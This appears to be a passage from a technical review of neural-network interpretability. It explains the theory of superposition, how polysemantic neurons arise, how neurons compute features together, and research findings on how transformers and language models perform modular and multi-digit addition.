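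0.68 × neuron 5039 + 0.38 × neuron 7405 + 0.15 × neuron 10100 + 0.09 × neuron 4137

This combination has a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the real decoder, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The transcoder has joined several mixed neurons into one unit with a short description. A list of meanings for neuron 5039 would include "red" but leave out the neurons that distinguish "red" from "transparent".

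Whether such a list is short enough to count as a compact description depends on how quickly its entries become less important. Suppose a neuron has 100 meanings that each account for part of its variance. If the share of the meaning ranked r is proportional to 1/r², the first two account for more than 70% of the total. If it is proportional to 1/r, it takes the first 21 to pass 70%. Both neurons could have the same clear theme in their ten strongest examples, and a person who read only those examples would describe both neurons equally well.

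## Theory of how neurons share features

The theory of superposition gives some idea of what determines how many meanings a mixed neuron has. It relies on small networks whose features researchers choose, so the features are known. It is uncertain how far the results apply to language models.

### Fitting n features into m dimensions

Suppose a layer represents n features in m dimensions, with n larger than m. Feature i has a value xᵢ, which is zero when the feature is inactive, and a direction wᵢ. The layer's activation vector is

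h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

A later layer can read feature i by taking the dot product of h with wᵢ. If every direction has length 1, the result is

wᵢ · h = xᵢ + (sum over all j ≠ i of xⱼ × (wᵢ · wⱼ))

The part in brackets is interference from other features. It disappears if all the directions are perpendicular, but m dimensions can hold only m perpendicular directions. They can hold far more if the directions only need to be nearly perpendicular. A standard bound guarantees at least e^(ε²m/4) directions whose pairwise cosines are all smaller than ε. With m = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is e^25, or about 70 billion.

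The number of features active at once sets the tighter limit. The cosine between two random directions in m dimensions is typically about 1/√m, so k other active features, each with a value of 1, typically cause interference of about √(k/m). In 10,000 dimensions, 50 active features cause interference of about 0.07, which a later layer can filter out. With 2,500 active features, the interference is about 0.5, and inactive features often look half active.

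In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it. The rebuilt value of feature i is ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ), where h is the compressed vector, wᵢ is the feature's direction and bᵢ is a learned constant. The smallest case has two features in one dimension. Their directions are +1 and −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. With the constants at zero, the network returns ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. These values are exactly right when only one feature is active. But if x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5, then h = 0.3 and the network returns 0.3 and 0.

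Whether this is a good bargain depends on how rare the features are. Suppose each one is active with probability p, independently of the other, and its value is then spread evenly between 0 and 1. When both are active, each rebuilt value is wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose average square is 1/6. The expected squared error is therefore

sharing the dimension: p² × (1/6 + 1/6) = p²/3

The alternative is to give the dimension to the first feature and always predict the average for the second, which costs the second feature's variance:

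leaving one feature out: p/3 − p²/4

Sharing has the lower error if p is below 4/7, and at p = 0.01 its error is about 99 times smaller. The error from leaving a feature out is roughly proportional to p, because it occurs whenever the feature is active, while the error from interference is proportional to p², because it occurs only when two features are active together.

The ReLU is essential here. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that in this two-feature case, any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. In the example with p = 0.01, the ReLU readout has an R² of 0.995, while the best linear readout has an R² of 0.5. A linear probe can therefore make a feature look poorly represented when the next layer's neurons could read it almost perfectly.

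### Which features have to share

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measured how much of a dimension each feature gets. They call this its capacity:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / (sum over all j of (wᵢ · wⱼ)²)

The sum includes feature i itself, and the directions can have any length. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. The two features in the example above each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and five features arranged as a regular pentagon in two dimensions each have 2/5. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

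A network with the lowest possible error gives each feature more capacity until the benefit of adding a little more falls to a threshold common to all features. A feature gets a whole dimension if this benefit is still above the threshold at full capacity, and gets no capacity if the benefit is below the threshold even at zero. Only features between these two cases share dimensions.

Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that estimates a weighted sum of squared features. If v is a feature's weight in that sum, λ is a threshold set by the competition for dimensions, and K is the features' kurtosis, then the feature

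- gets a whole dimension if v is above λ,
- shares if v is between 2λ/(K − 1) and λ,
- gets nothing if v is lower still.

Kurtosis, K, measures how much of a variable's spread comes from rare, large values. It is 3 for a normally distributed feature and 3/p for a feature that is nonzero with probability p and normally distributed when nonzero. When p = 1, the middle range vanishes and no features share dimensions. When p = 0.01, K is 300 and the range extends down to about λ/150, so a feature with a hundredth of the weight needed for its own dimension still gets a small fraction of one.

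This would explain why one layer can contain both clean and mixed neurons if each dimension matched a single neuron, but it doesn't have to. The network in this model sums its neurons' squared activations, and rotating all the feature directions together doesn't change that sum, so a feature with a capacity of 1 could be spread across many neurons.

Elhage and colleagues modeled real neurons more closely with a network that computes absolute values. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each feature needs two neurons, so 40 neurons can compute only 20 features without sharing. They trained networks with 40 neurons on 100 features of declining importance. When each feature was active at least 30% of the time, every neuron served a single feature. At 3%, a few neurons each served many features of low importance, and at 0.1% every neuron served many features. At the levels in between, the neurons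 for the most important features tended to serve only one each.

Many neurons in these networks had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Such a neuron's strongest activations come from that one feature, and its weaker activations come from a mixture. Later researchers found the same pattern in Gemma's neurons.

Some neurons made sense only when paired with others. In simplified form, one neuron has input weights of 2 and −1/2 for two features, and output weights of 1/2 and 2. If the first feature is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, and it adds a correct 1 to the first output and a false 4 to the second. If the second feature is −1, the activation is 1/2, and the neuron adds a correct 1 to the second output and only 1/4 to the first. Another neuron strongly suppresses the second output when the first feature would have raised it. The final ReLU turns any negative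 result into zero, so the suppression can safely overshoot. It might be easy to state when this second neuron fires, but its purpose is to cancel the first neuron's error.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports a similar sorting in toy networks with 1,000 features. The lengths of the feature directions cluster near 0 or 1, and more frequent features tend to have longer directions. Sparsity and importance alone don't determine the degree of superposition, because it also changes with weight decay, a training setting that shrinks a network's weights.

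The evidence from language models is less direct. In the toy networks, superposition produces large input weights and negative constants, which filter out weak interference. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in the first quarter of Pythia's MLP layers, and concluded that those layers use much more superposition than the rest. This fits their finding that clean neurons for contexts such as Python code are mostly in the middle layers.

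### From five features to a hundred

If each of n features uses r of a layer's m neurons, the average neuron serves n × r / m features. In one of Elhage and colleagues' networks, with ten very rare features and five neurons, each feature used a pair of neurons. The average neuron therefore served four features, and a later layer could identify a feature from the two neurons that were on together. If a layer had ten times as many features as neurons, and each feature used ten neurons, the average neuron would serve 100 features.

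If a neuron is on when any of five independent features is active, and each feature is active 1% of the time, the neuron is on for 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% of inputs. An OR of all five features describes the neuron exactly. A rule that uses only one of them has a precision of 1, because the neuron is on whenever that feature is active, but its recall is only 0.01/0.049 = 0.20 and its F1 is 0.34.

The table compares this neuron with one that has 100 such features and is on for 63% of inputs. The R² values are for an activation of 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off.

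| Features of the neuron | Description | Precision | Recall | F1 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One feature | 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 5 | OR of four features | 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 5 | OR of all five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | One feature | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 100 | OR of five features | 1 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 100 | OR of 42 features | 1 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 100 | OR of 80 features | 1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
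| 100 | OR of all 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | "Always on" | 0.63 | 1 | 0.78 | 0 |

A tree of depth four can test four of the five features, which is enough to pass a threshold of 0.7 on either F1 or R². The 100-feature neuron needs an OR of 42 features to pass on F1 and 80 to pass on R². The rule "always on" also passes on F1 for this neuron. Similarly, a formula that is almost always true scored well for neuron 473 in the text model that Mu and Andreas studied.

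Both neurons follow the same kind of rule, and there is no exact number of features at which it stops being compact. Even a list of 100 features is much shorter than a table of activations on a billion tokens. But no short version of that list would describe the neuron nearly as well, because the features all contribute about equally. The exception is when a single phrase can replace the list, for example if each feature stands for a different city. Features can share a neuron with little interference if they rarely occur together, whether or not they are otherwise related, so superposition doesn't make such groups especially likely.

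### Computing many ANDs with fewer neurons

An MLP layer stores features and also computes new ones from them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that receives n yes/no features and has to compute the AND of every pair. One neuron can compute A AND B as ReLU(A + B − 1), but with one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons.

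Their construction needs far fewer. Here is a version with 10,000 neurons:

1. Connect each neuron to each of the 1,000 features with a probability of 0.1 and a weight of 1, which gives it about 100 features.
2. Set each neuron's constant to −1, so that its activation is the number of its features that are active, minus 1, or zero if fewer than two are active.
3. To read A AND B, average the activations of the neurons that are connected to both A and B. There are about 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 100 of them.

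Suppose that exactly two features are active in the whole layer.

| Active features | Which of the 100 neurons fire | Readout for A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | All of them | 1 |
| A and C | Those also connected to C, about 10 | About 0.1 |
| C and D | Those also connected to C and D, about 1 | About 0.01 |

A threshold of 0.5 separates the right answer from the wrong ones. The readouts rise and get noisier as more features become active, so the method only works for sparse inputs. With four active features, the average readout is about 1.2 if both A and B are active and about 0.3 if only one of A and B is.

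The layer computes about 50 ANDs per neuron, and each AND appears only in the average of about 100 neurons. A single neuron fires when at least two of its 100 features are active. Written as an OR of ANDs, that rule has 4,950 clauses, and "A AND B" is one of them. The neuron would fail every rule test described so far, and listing its meanings would be impractical. Yet three short steps describe how the whole layer works. If language models compute this way, many neurons in the remainder have a simple function that is visible only when the neurons are studied as a group.

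Hänni and colleagues prove general versions of this result. They assume that at most a fixed number of features are active at once, and require a linear readout of every AND to be accurate within a set error on every allowed input. The number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log n if each feature arrives on its own input, and as √n times a power of log n if the inputs are themselves in superposition. The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, n^(2/3), for the second case. A deep network that computes one set of features from another, layer after layer, needs about n^(2/3) neurons per layer, ignoring powers of log n. It also needs extra layers that remove interference before it builds up.

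Those extra layers suggest another kind of neuron that is hard to describe, one that mostly removes interference. It would respond to errors in the model's representation, which may not correspond to any property of the text. There is weak evidence of error correction in GPT-2 small, whose output barely changes when its activations move slightly from their normal values.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks that must compute M chosen ANDs and also pack the results into superposition for the next layer. It proves lower limits on the size of such networks by counting how many different tasks the same architecture must be able to handle. A simple case is a network that puts 1,000 yes/no features into a new order. There are 1,000! possible orders, and each needs a different setting of the weights, so the weights must contain at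 least log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530 bits. At eight bits per weight, that is about 1,070 weights, roughly the number in a 33-by-33 matrix for 33 neurons.

They found that computing M chosen ANDs takes at least on the order of √(M log M) neurons, and they gave an exact construction that uses on the order of √M × log M. Therefore, m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m features in superposition, although they can store exponentially many. The construction assumes that only a few inputs are active at once. The bound assumes a fixed number of bits per weight and applies to networks that must be able to perform any task of the given type, so a model whose task has a lot of regular structure might need fewer neurons.

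This is consistent with the much lower numbers in the earlier theorems. Computing the ANDs of all pairs is a single task, so the weights don't have to record which pairs someone chose. Hänni and colleagues also use a separate linear readout to extract the results and don't count its weights.

It is unclear how closely trained models follow either construction. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all the pairwise ANDs linearly readable. That makes it plausible that training can find such solutions, but it also means a probe can find "A AND B" in a model that never uses it. One of Adler and Shavit's techniques gives each output its own group of neurons, which overlaps with other outputs' groups, and they report that later work found this technique in small trained networks. *Compressed Computation* (2025), by contrast, describes dense circuits in a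 toy model of the all-pairs task. That model has few neurons but plenty of weights, so it doesn't approach the limits Adler and Shavit proved.

### Mixing by accident

Superposition explains mixed neurons by the network having more features than neurons. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2023) shows that neurons can also become mixed when there are enough of them to give each feature its own. Before training, a network's weights are random, so two unrelated features may happen to be strongest on the same neuron. Some common training conditions, such as a penalty on large activations or noise in the neurons, favour concentrating each feature on few neurons, so training strengthens the accidental overlap.

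A rough calculation shows how common this could be. If each of n features settles on one of m neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is

n(n − 1) / (2m)

With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, about 50 pairs of features would share a neuron by chance. But most of these mixed neurons would have only two features. Even with equal numbers of features and neurons, only about 0.4% of neurons would have five or more. If chance were the main cause of mixing, most of the remaining neurons should represent short lists of features, and the "OR of five features" in the table would be an extreme case.

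The two accounts also differ on what separating the features would require. Accidental mixing brings no benefit, so a network of the same size could give each feature its own neuron without performing worse. Under superposition, the network would need more neurons or would have to lose some features. A second training run could also help distinguish the accounts, because accidental pairs should change between runs, whereas in Elhage and colleagues' networks the pairing depended partly on which features occur together. Both processes could operate in the same model, and Lecomte and colleagues present accidental mixing as an addition to superposition.

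### Representations that don't fit a sparse list

All of these accounts assume that the model represents separate features. The results on superposition also assume that few features are active at once. Hänni and colleagues say it is an open question whether even a significant fraction of features in real models are sparse.

Some features need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and the months as points around another. A neuron that reads such a circle can still have a short description. For example, a neuron that responds most to Wednesday could have an activation of 1 on Wednesday, 0.62 on Tuesday and Thursday, and zero on the other days. The rule "Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday" then has an F1 of 1 and, if the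 days are equally common, an R² of 0.91. Rules would work less well for a representation of a quantity with many possible values, such as a position in a long text.

Dense features are active on a large share of tokens. SAE training discourages them, and some researchers thought the ones that appeared anyway were faults of the method. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argued that many are real. When they removed the directions of the dense features from a model's activations and trained a new SAE, few new dense features appeared. Some of the dense features they identified track position in the text, parts of speech, or how uncertain the model's next prediction should be.

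A small dense signal can greatly lower the R² of a neuron's rule without affecting the neuron's strongest examples, much as the weak activations did for the invented "apologies" neuron. For example, a feature might be active on 1% of tokens and raise a neuron's activation by 1. If the activation also drifts by about 0.1 on every token, a perfect rule for that feature has an R² of 0.50.

The error left by SAEs might be another sign of structure that sparse lists miss. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear map could predict about half of this error from the model's activations, and could predict its size on each token even better. Larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same texts as smaller ones. If the error consisted only of rare features the dictionary hadn't yet learned, larger dictionaries should steadily remove it.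 The half that a linear map couldn't predict seemed to contain fewer of these unlearned features. But Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAE itself introduces some error, so the total error doesn't measure how much of the model's computation is dense.

On this account, longer OR rules and larger feature dictionaries would do little to reduce the number of neurons without compact descriptions. Weighted sums or descriptions of shapes might work for these neurons, as a sum would for the clock neurons in the Othello model. If superposition is the better explanation, however, a good enough dictionary would allow most of them to be described in short statements about features, even where statements about the neurons themselves stay long.

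Even a very accurate dictionary might not contain the model's basic units. Grindrod (2026) raises this problem in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, where he defends holism, the view that words have their meanings through their relations to other words. He thinks language models fit this view because they place words with similar meanings close together. SAEs seem to support a rival view in which the meaning of "king" is built from parts such as "royal" and "masculine". Grindrod replies that successful reconstruction from features doesn't show that those features are parts of meaning. If someone cut printed words into narrow strips, the strips could be recombined into many words, but no strip would carry a piece of meaning. He adds that SAE features are often far too specific to be basic, and that pressure for sparsity distorts them. For example, an SAE may learn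 "women's names other than Lily" because a separate feature already covers Lily. He concludes that features belong in the same network of similarities as words, provided that features can be counted. That isn't obvious, because there is always another direction between any two. His argument is strong against treating SAE features as the building blocks of word meaning, but it leaves open whether a model computes with them. Even if "references to roofs" is a poor building block for meaning, a later neuron could respond to exactly that feature.

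## Distributed computations that have been worked out

Researchers have worked out in detail a few computations that neurons carry out jointly. Most are in arithmetic, where researchers can run a small model on every possible input and know from mathematics what a solution might look like.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Clocks add hours modulo 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and at first only memorised those pairs. Much later in training, it abruptly became accurate on the other pairs too, a change known as grokking.

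The trained network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines the two numbers as the standard identities require:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Adding angles reduces the sum to its remainder, because a full turn leads back to the start. The logit for each possible answer c is a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over several frequencies w. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

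The network needs several frequencies because, with only one, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With a frequency of 14 alone, the right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 8 away from it scores 0.998, since 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the same wrong answer scores 1.40.

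Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activation with a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of the two angles. A formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%). These neurons have compact descriptions, since a formula with at most 13 coefficients replaces a table of 12,769 activations. Replacing the activations of all 433 neurons with their formulas raised the prediction error by only 3% and didn't change accuracy. The other 79 neurons fell short of the 85% mark, even though the network's overall method is known.

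The same neurons would fail a rule test if the rules used an unsuitable vocabulary. For example, if a neuron's activation is cos(wa) and a decision tree of depth four can only split on conditions such as "the first number is 17", the tree can single out only four of the 113 numbers, which gives an R² of about 0.07.

A neuron's activation also mixes terms needed to compute the answer with terms that aren't. The output weights add up the neurons so that the useful terms accumulate. For each of the five frequencies, two weighted sums of activations approximate multiples of cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which explain 93% to 98% of the variance in those sums. Keeping only these ten sums halved the prediction error, and removing them made the network perform worse than random guessing. Deleting the unneeded terms from the formulas of the 433 neurons reduced the error by 77%. A description that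 captures a neuron's full activation therefore includes activity that slightly harms the network's predictions.

### Adding up bent waves

Nanda and colleagues didn't work out how ReLU neurons produce these products. A simpler sum illustrates the principle. Let θ be an angle in the input, and give each of n neurons its own phase φ, with the phases evenly spaced around the circle from 0. A neuron's activation is ReLU(cos(θ − φ)), so it is active when θ is within 90 degrees of φ. Now weight each activation by cos φ:

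estimate = (4/n) × (sum over all neurons of ReLU(cos(θ − φ)) × cos φ)

With five neurons, the phases are 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. At θ = 0°, the activations are 1, 0.309, 0, 0 and 0.309. The weighted sum is 1 + 0.095 + 0.095 = 1.191, and four-fifths of that is 0.953, close to the true cosine of 1.

| θ | cos θ | 3 neurons | 5 neurons | 7 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1.333 | 0.953 | 1.016 |
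| 60° | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.574 | 0.545 |
| 90° | 0 | −0.577 | −0.145 | −0.069 |

The error shrinks in every row as the number of neurons grows. The errors at 90° are also the largest at any angle.

Any even number of neurons from four up gives cos θ exactly, because each neuron has a partner with the opposite phase and the bends in their activations cancel: ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. This exposes a weakness of the example, since the layer doesn't need neurons to produce cos θ if the input already contains it. The neuron with φ = 0° also predicts 84% of the variance in cos θ by itself.

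If we weight the neurons by cos 2φ instead, their sum approximates a multiple of cos 2θ. No weighted sum of cos θ and sin θ can produce this, so the neurons are now essential. The best single neuron predicts only 15% of the variance in cos 2θ, so nearly all of the result comes from adding the neurons up.

Each neuron in these sums has a one-line formula, but none has a separate role. In a group of 128, removing the neuron with φ = 0° changes the estimate of cos θ by at most 4/128, or about 0.03.

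### An MLP that approximates an integral

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found sums of this kind in trained networks that add modulo 59. Attention in these networks is fixed, so the MLP layer receives the average of the two numbers' points on the circle. For the cosine, with w now equal to 2πk/59, the average is

(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) / 2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2)

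The midpoint of the two points therefore gives half the angle the network needs, so the MLP has to double it. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described this method in 2023, naming it the "pizza" algorithm to distinguish it from the "clock" method that Nanda and colleagues had found. They confirmed the doubling by running every input, but this didn't explain how the neurons do it.

In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, one frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in most neurons' inputs. Each neuron's output weights have almost exactly twice the phase of its input, as in the cos 2φ example, and the phases are spread roughly evenly. Yip and colleagues noticed that such a sum approximates the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one rectangle. Its phase sets the rectangle's position, the size of its weights sets the width, and its activation times the cosine in its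 output weights sets the height. With infinitely many neurons, the area would be

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) × cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is a multiple of the score that the network needs for each answer c.

The sum in the trained network differs from the integral by 3% to 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. Yip and colleagues also proved upper bounds on this error from the weights alone, without running the network on every pair. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, which limits the area a rectangle of a given width can miss. The bounds are 48% to 70%. They guarantee something because they are below 100%, but they are at least ten times the real error. Much of the gap arises because errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, which the researchers had no efficient way to include in the proof.

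Yip and colleagues then repeated the analysis on 150 more networks with different random starts. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output. Those 100 networks had 358 combinations of network and frequency, and in 82% of these combinations the measured errors were all below 10%. They conclude that most trained networks work this way. That seems fair for the general idea, but a third of the networks failed the frequency check, and only 54 passed the test for evenly spread phases.

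The method is also less reliable when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre and its angle is hard to recover. Most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, and this small component compensates by raising the right answer's logit on exactly those pairs. The pizza formula explains 86% of the variance in the network's logits, while the clock formula, which does not have this weakness, explains 98%. Describing a neuron by its main frequency alone would capture over 96% of the variance in its input but omit the small component that makes the network reliable.

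*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that different architectures use different numbers of frequencies and that changing the training settings can produce a different circuit. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) also found reliance on a few frequencies in small models that learned modular arithmetic in two synthetic languages. Keeping only the average and five frequency components of the MLP activations preserved the models' performance, and removing those five components cut accuracy by at least 96 percentage points for every random seed analysed.

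### Arithmetic heuristics in language models

A large language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text, alongside everything else, so it may not learn a single, simple method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, chiefly Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They measured each neuron's effect by replacing its activation with the one it has on a different problem. About 200 neurons per layer in the second half of Llama3-8B, or 1.5% of each layer, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. This gave them 3,200 important neurons for each of the four basic operations.

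They plotted the activations of these neurons on a grid of the two numbers, looked for recognisable patterns and defined five types of heuristic:

| Type | Example of when the neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The first number is even |
| Digit pattern | One number has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place |
| Equal numbers | The two numbers are the same |
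| Several results (division only) | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

A program then compared every important neuron with every heuristic. If a heuristic covered k problems, the program took the k problems on which the neuron scored highest, and the neuron passed if the heuristic covered at least 60% of them. For heuristics that directly promote an answer, the score was the neuron's activation multiplied by how much its output raises the logit of the correct result.

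In Llama3-8B, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one heuristic. This is the highest share of describable neurons in any of the language-model studies so far, but the test was lenient. Because the two lists have the same length, precision, recall and F1 all equal the overlap, so the pass mark is an F1 of 0.6. Some heuristics are so broad that a neuron can come close to passing by chance. For example, a neuron unrelated to parity would overlap by about 50% with "the first number is even". The test also covers only arithmetic prompts with numbers up to 300, so it doesn't show what these neurons do on other text.

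The ablations are better evidence that the heuristics matter. Nikankin and colleagues set all neurons of one heuristic to zero and tested problems that the model had answered correctly. On problems that the heuristic covers, average accuracy fell by 29 points from 95%, more than on other problems. Removing neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem did much more damage than removing equally many neurons from heuristics that didn't apply.

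They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or a memorised table. Lin and colleagues used the same phrase for OthelloGPT. Each heuristic slightly raises the logits of many possible answers, and all the heuristics that apply raise the logit of the right answer. Their analysis of mistakes only partly supports this account. On average, problems that the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but together these neurons raised the right answer's logit slightly less.

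### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They found that these models represent a number by both its size, along a line, and its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. For instance, the position on the period-10 circle gives the last digit. They call this combination a helix and propose that the models add with a version of the clock method.

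Their most detailed evidence comes from GPT-J on sums of two numbers below 100. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. GPT-J could complete 80% of the prompts using about 4,600 neurons, or 1% of the total, with all the others fixed at their averages.

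Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the input to each of these neurons with a sum of linear terms and cosines in the two numbers and their total. The formula has 27 coefficients and phases for 10,000 possible problems. When the fitted values replaced the real inputs to these neurons, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

The trigonometric account has another gap besides the missing quarter. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how the MLPs turn the helices for the two numbers into the helix for their sum, which is the central step of the clock method. The evidence for the sum's helix was also weaker in Llama3.1-8B, possibly because its neurons are gated.

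### Can both accounts be right?

The two accounts conflict less over single neurons than their titles suggest. A neuron with the activation cos(2π(s − 3)/10), where s is the sum, would be most active exactly when s ends in 3, so its activations would overlap perfectly with the heuristic "the result ends in 3". It would also be one component of a trigonometric calculation with period 10. Matching 91% of neurons to heuristics therefore can't show that the neurons work independently. A good fit with cosines can't show that they work together either, because cosines with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 can approximate many rules about digits and ranges.

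In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) came closer to showing how the neurons combine. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later converts 14 to February, even though it represents months on a circle and could move six steps around it. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the residual stream from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. For over 60% of the questions about months, the model's answer after copying was the corresponding sum or a number exactly 100 too high, such as 114.

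To find where the addition happens, they searched for directions in the residual stream that carry each number and the sum. The two numbers combine in the MLP in layer 18. Only 28 of its neurons, or 0.2%, have output vectors that lie largely along the directions for the sum. Setting these 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%.

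The 28 neurons fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, the output vectors point in different directions on a plane. The activations scale these vectors, and the scaled vectors add up to one that points at the angle for the sum in that period. For 18 + 4, the group with period 2 indicates an even number and the group with period 5 indicates a remainder of 2, so the sum must end in 2. The group with period 20 narrows this to 2, 22, 42 and so on, and the groups with longer periods help choose among them.

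Some of the same neurons also look like heuristics. One of the two neurons with period 2 is active when an even and an odd number are added, and the other when two even numbers are added. Without these two neurons, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. Both accounts would predict this, since a parity heuristic is equivalent to a circle with period 2. The groups with more neurons better support the trigonometric account, because the direction of the group's total gives the answer and no single neuron does.

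Feucht and colleagues also found a possible source of the products that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. The neurons are gated, so each one multiplies two weighted sums. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one sum responds to the starting month, day or hour, and the other responds to the number of steps added. The trigonometric identities require multiplying a function of one number by a function of the other in this way. On plain addition problems, however, both sums respond to both numbers in all 28 neurons, so it is less clear how the neurons form the products there.

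The dispute remains open for language models in general. Feucht and colleagues studied addition in one layer of one model, and suspect their selection missed some neurons with long periods. Nikankin and colleagues also covered subtraction, multiplication and division, and found that nearly half of the important neurons differed between operations. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still lists heuristics, number geometry, symbolic pattern matching, and separate pathways for rough and exact calculation as competing explanations.

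### How far these cases extend to the remainder

In the arithmetic cases, a neuron can also fail a rule test because the test checks for exact numbers while the neuron responds to an angle. Such a neuron can still follow a short formula and contribute to a result that appears only when the outputs of a group of neurons are added together.

In these cases, researchers found short descriptions of most individual neurons once they knew which variables to use. None of the cases involves neurons like those in the theoretical layer that computes ANDs of many pairs, where only the group has a short description. The arithmetic results make it more plausible that some of the remaining neurons in large models have been described in the wrong terms. They offer much less support for the idea that neurons without any short description work together in an orderly way.

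The choice of tasks also limits how far the results generalise. Addition has an exact answer and a mathematical theory, and an experimenter can plot a neuron's activation for every pair of numbers on one grid, which isn't possible for most text. Even in Othello, where the rule for flipping a disc is exact, researchers have only a partial account of how the model computes the flips.

The researchers selected the neurons too, mostly for their effect on arithmetic. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues studied are about 0.006% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Nikankin and colleagues found no recognisable pattern in the 9% of important neurons that matched no heuristic, though they say these neurons may follow rules that people don't easily see.

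In the search that led to the 28 neurons, the researchers also had to name the quantity the model might be computing, in this case the sum. To apply the same search to neurons that fail rule tests on ordinary text, they would first have to guess what those neurons compute together.
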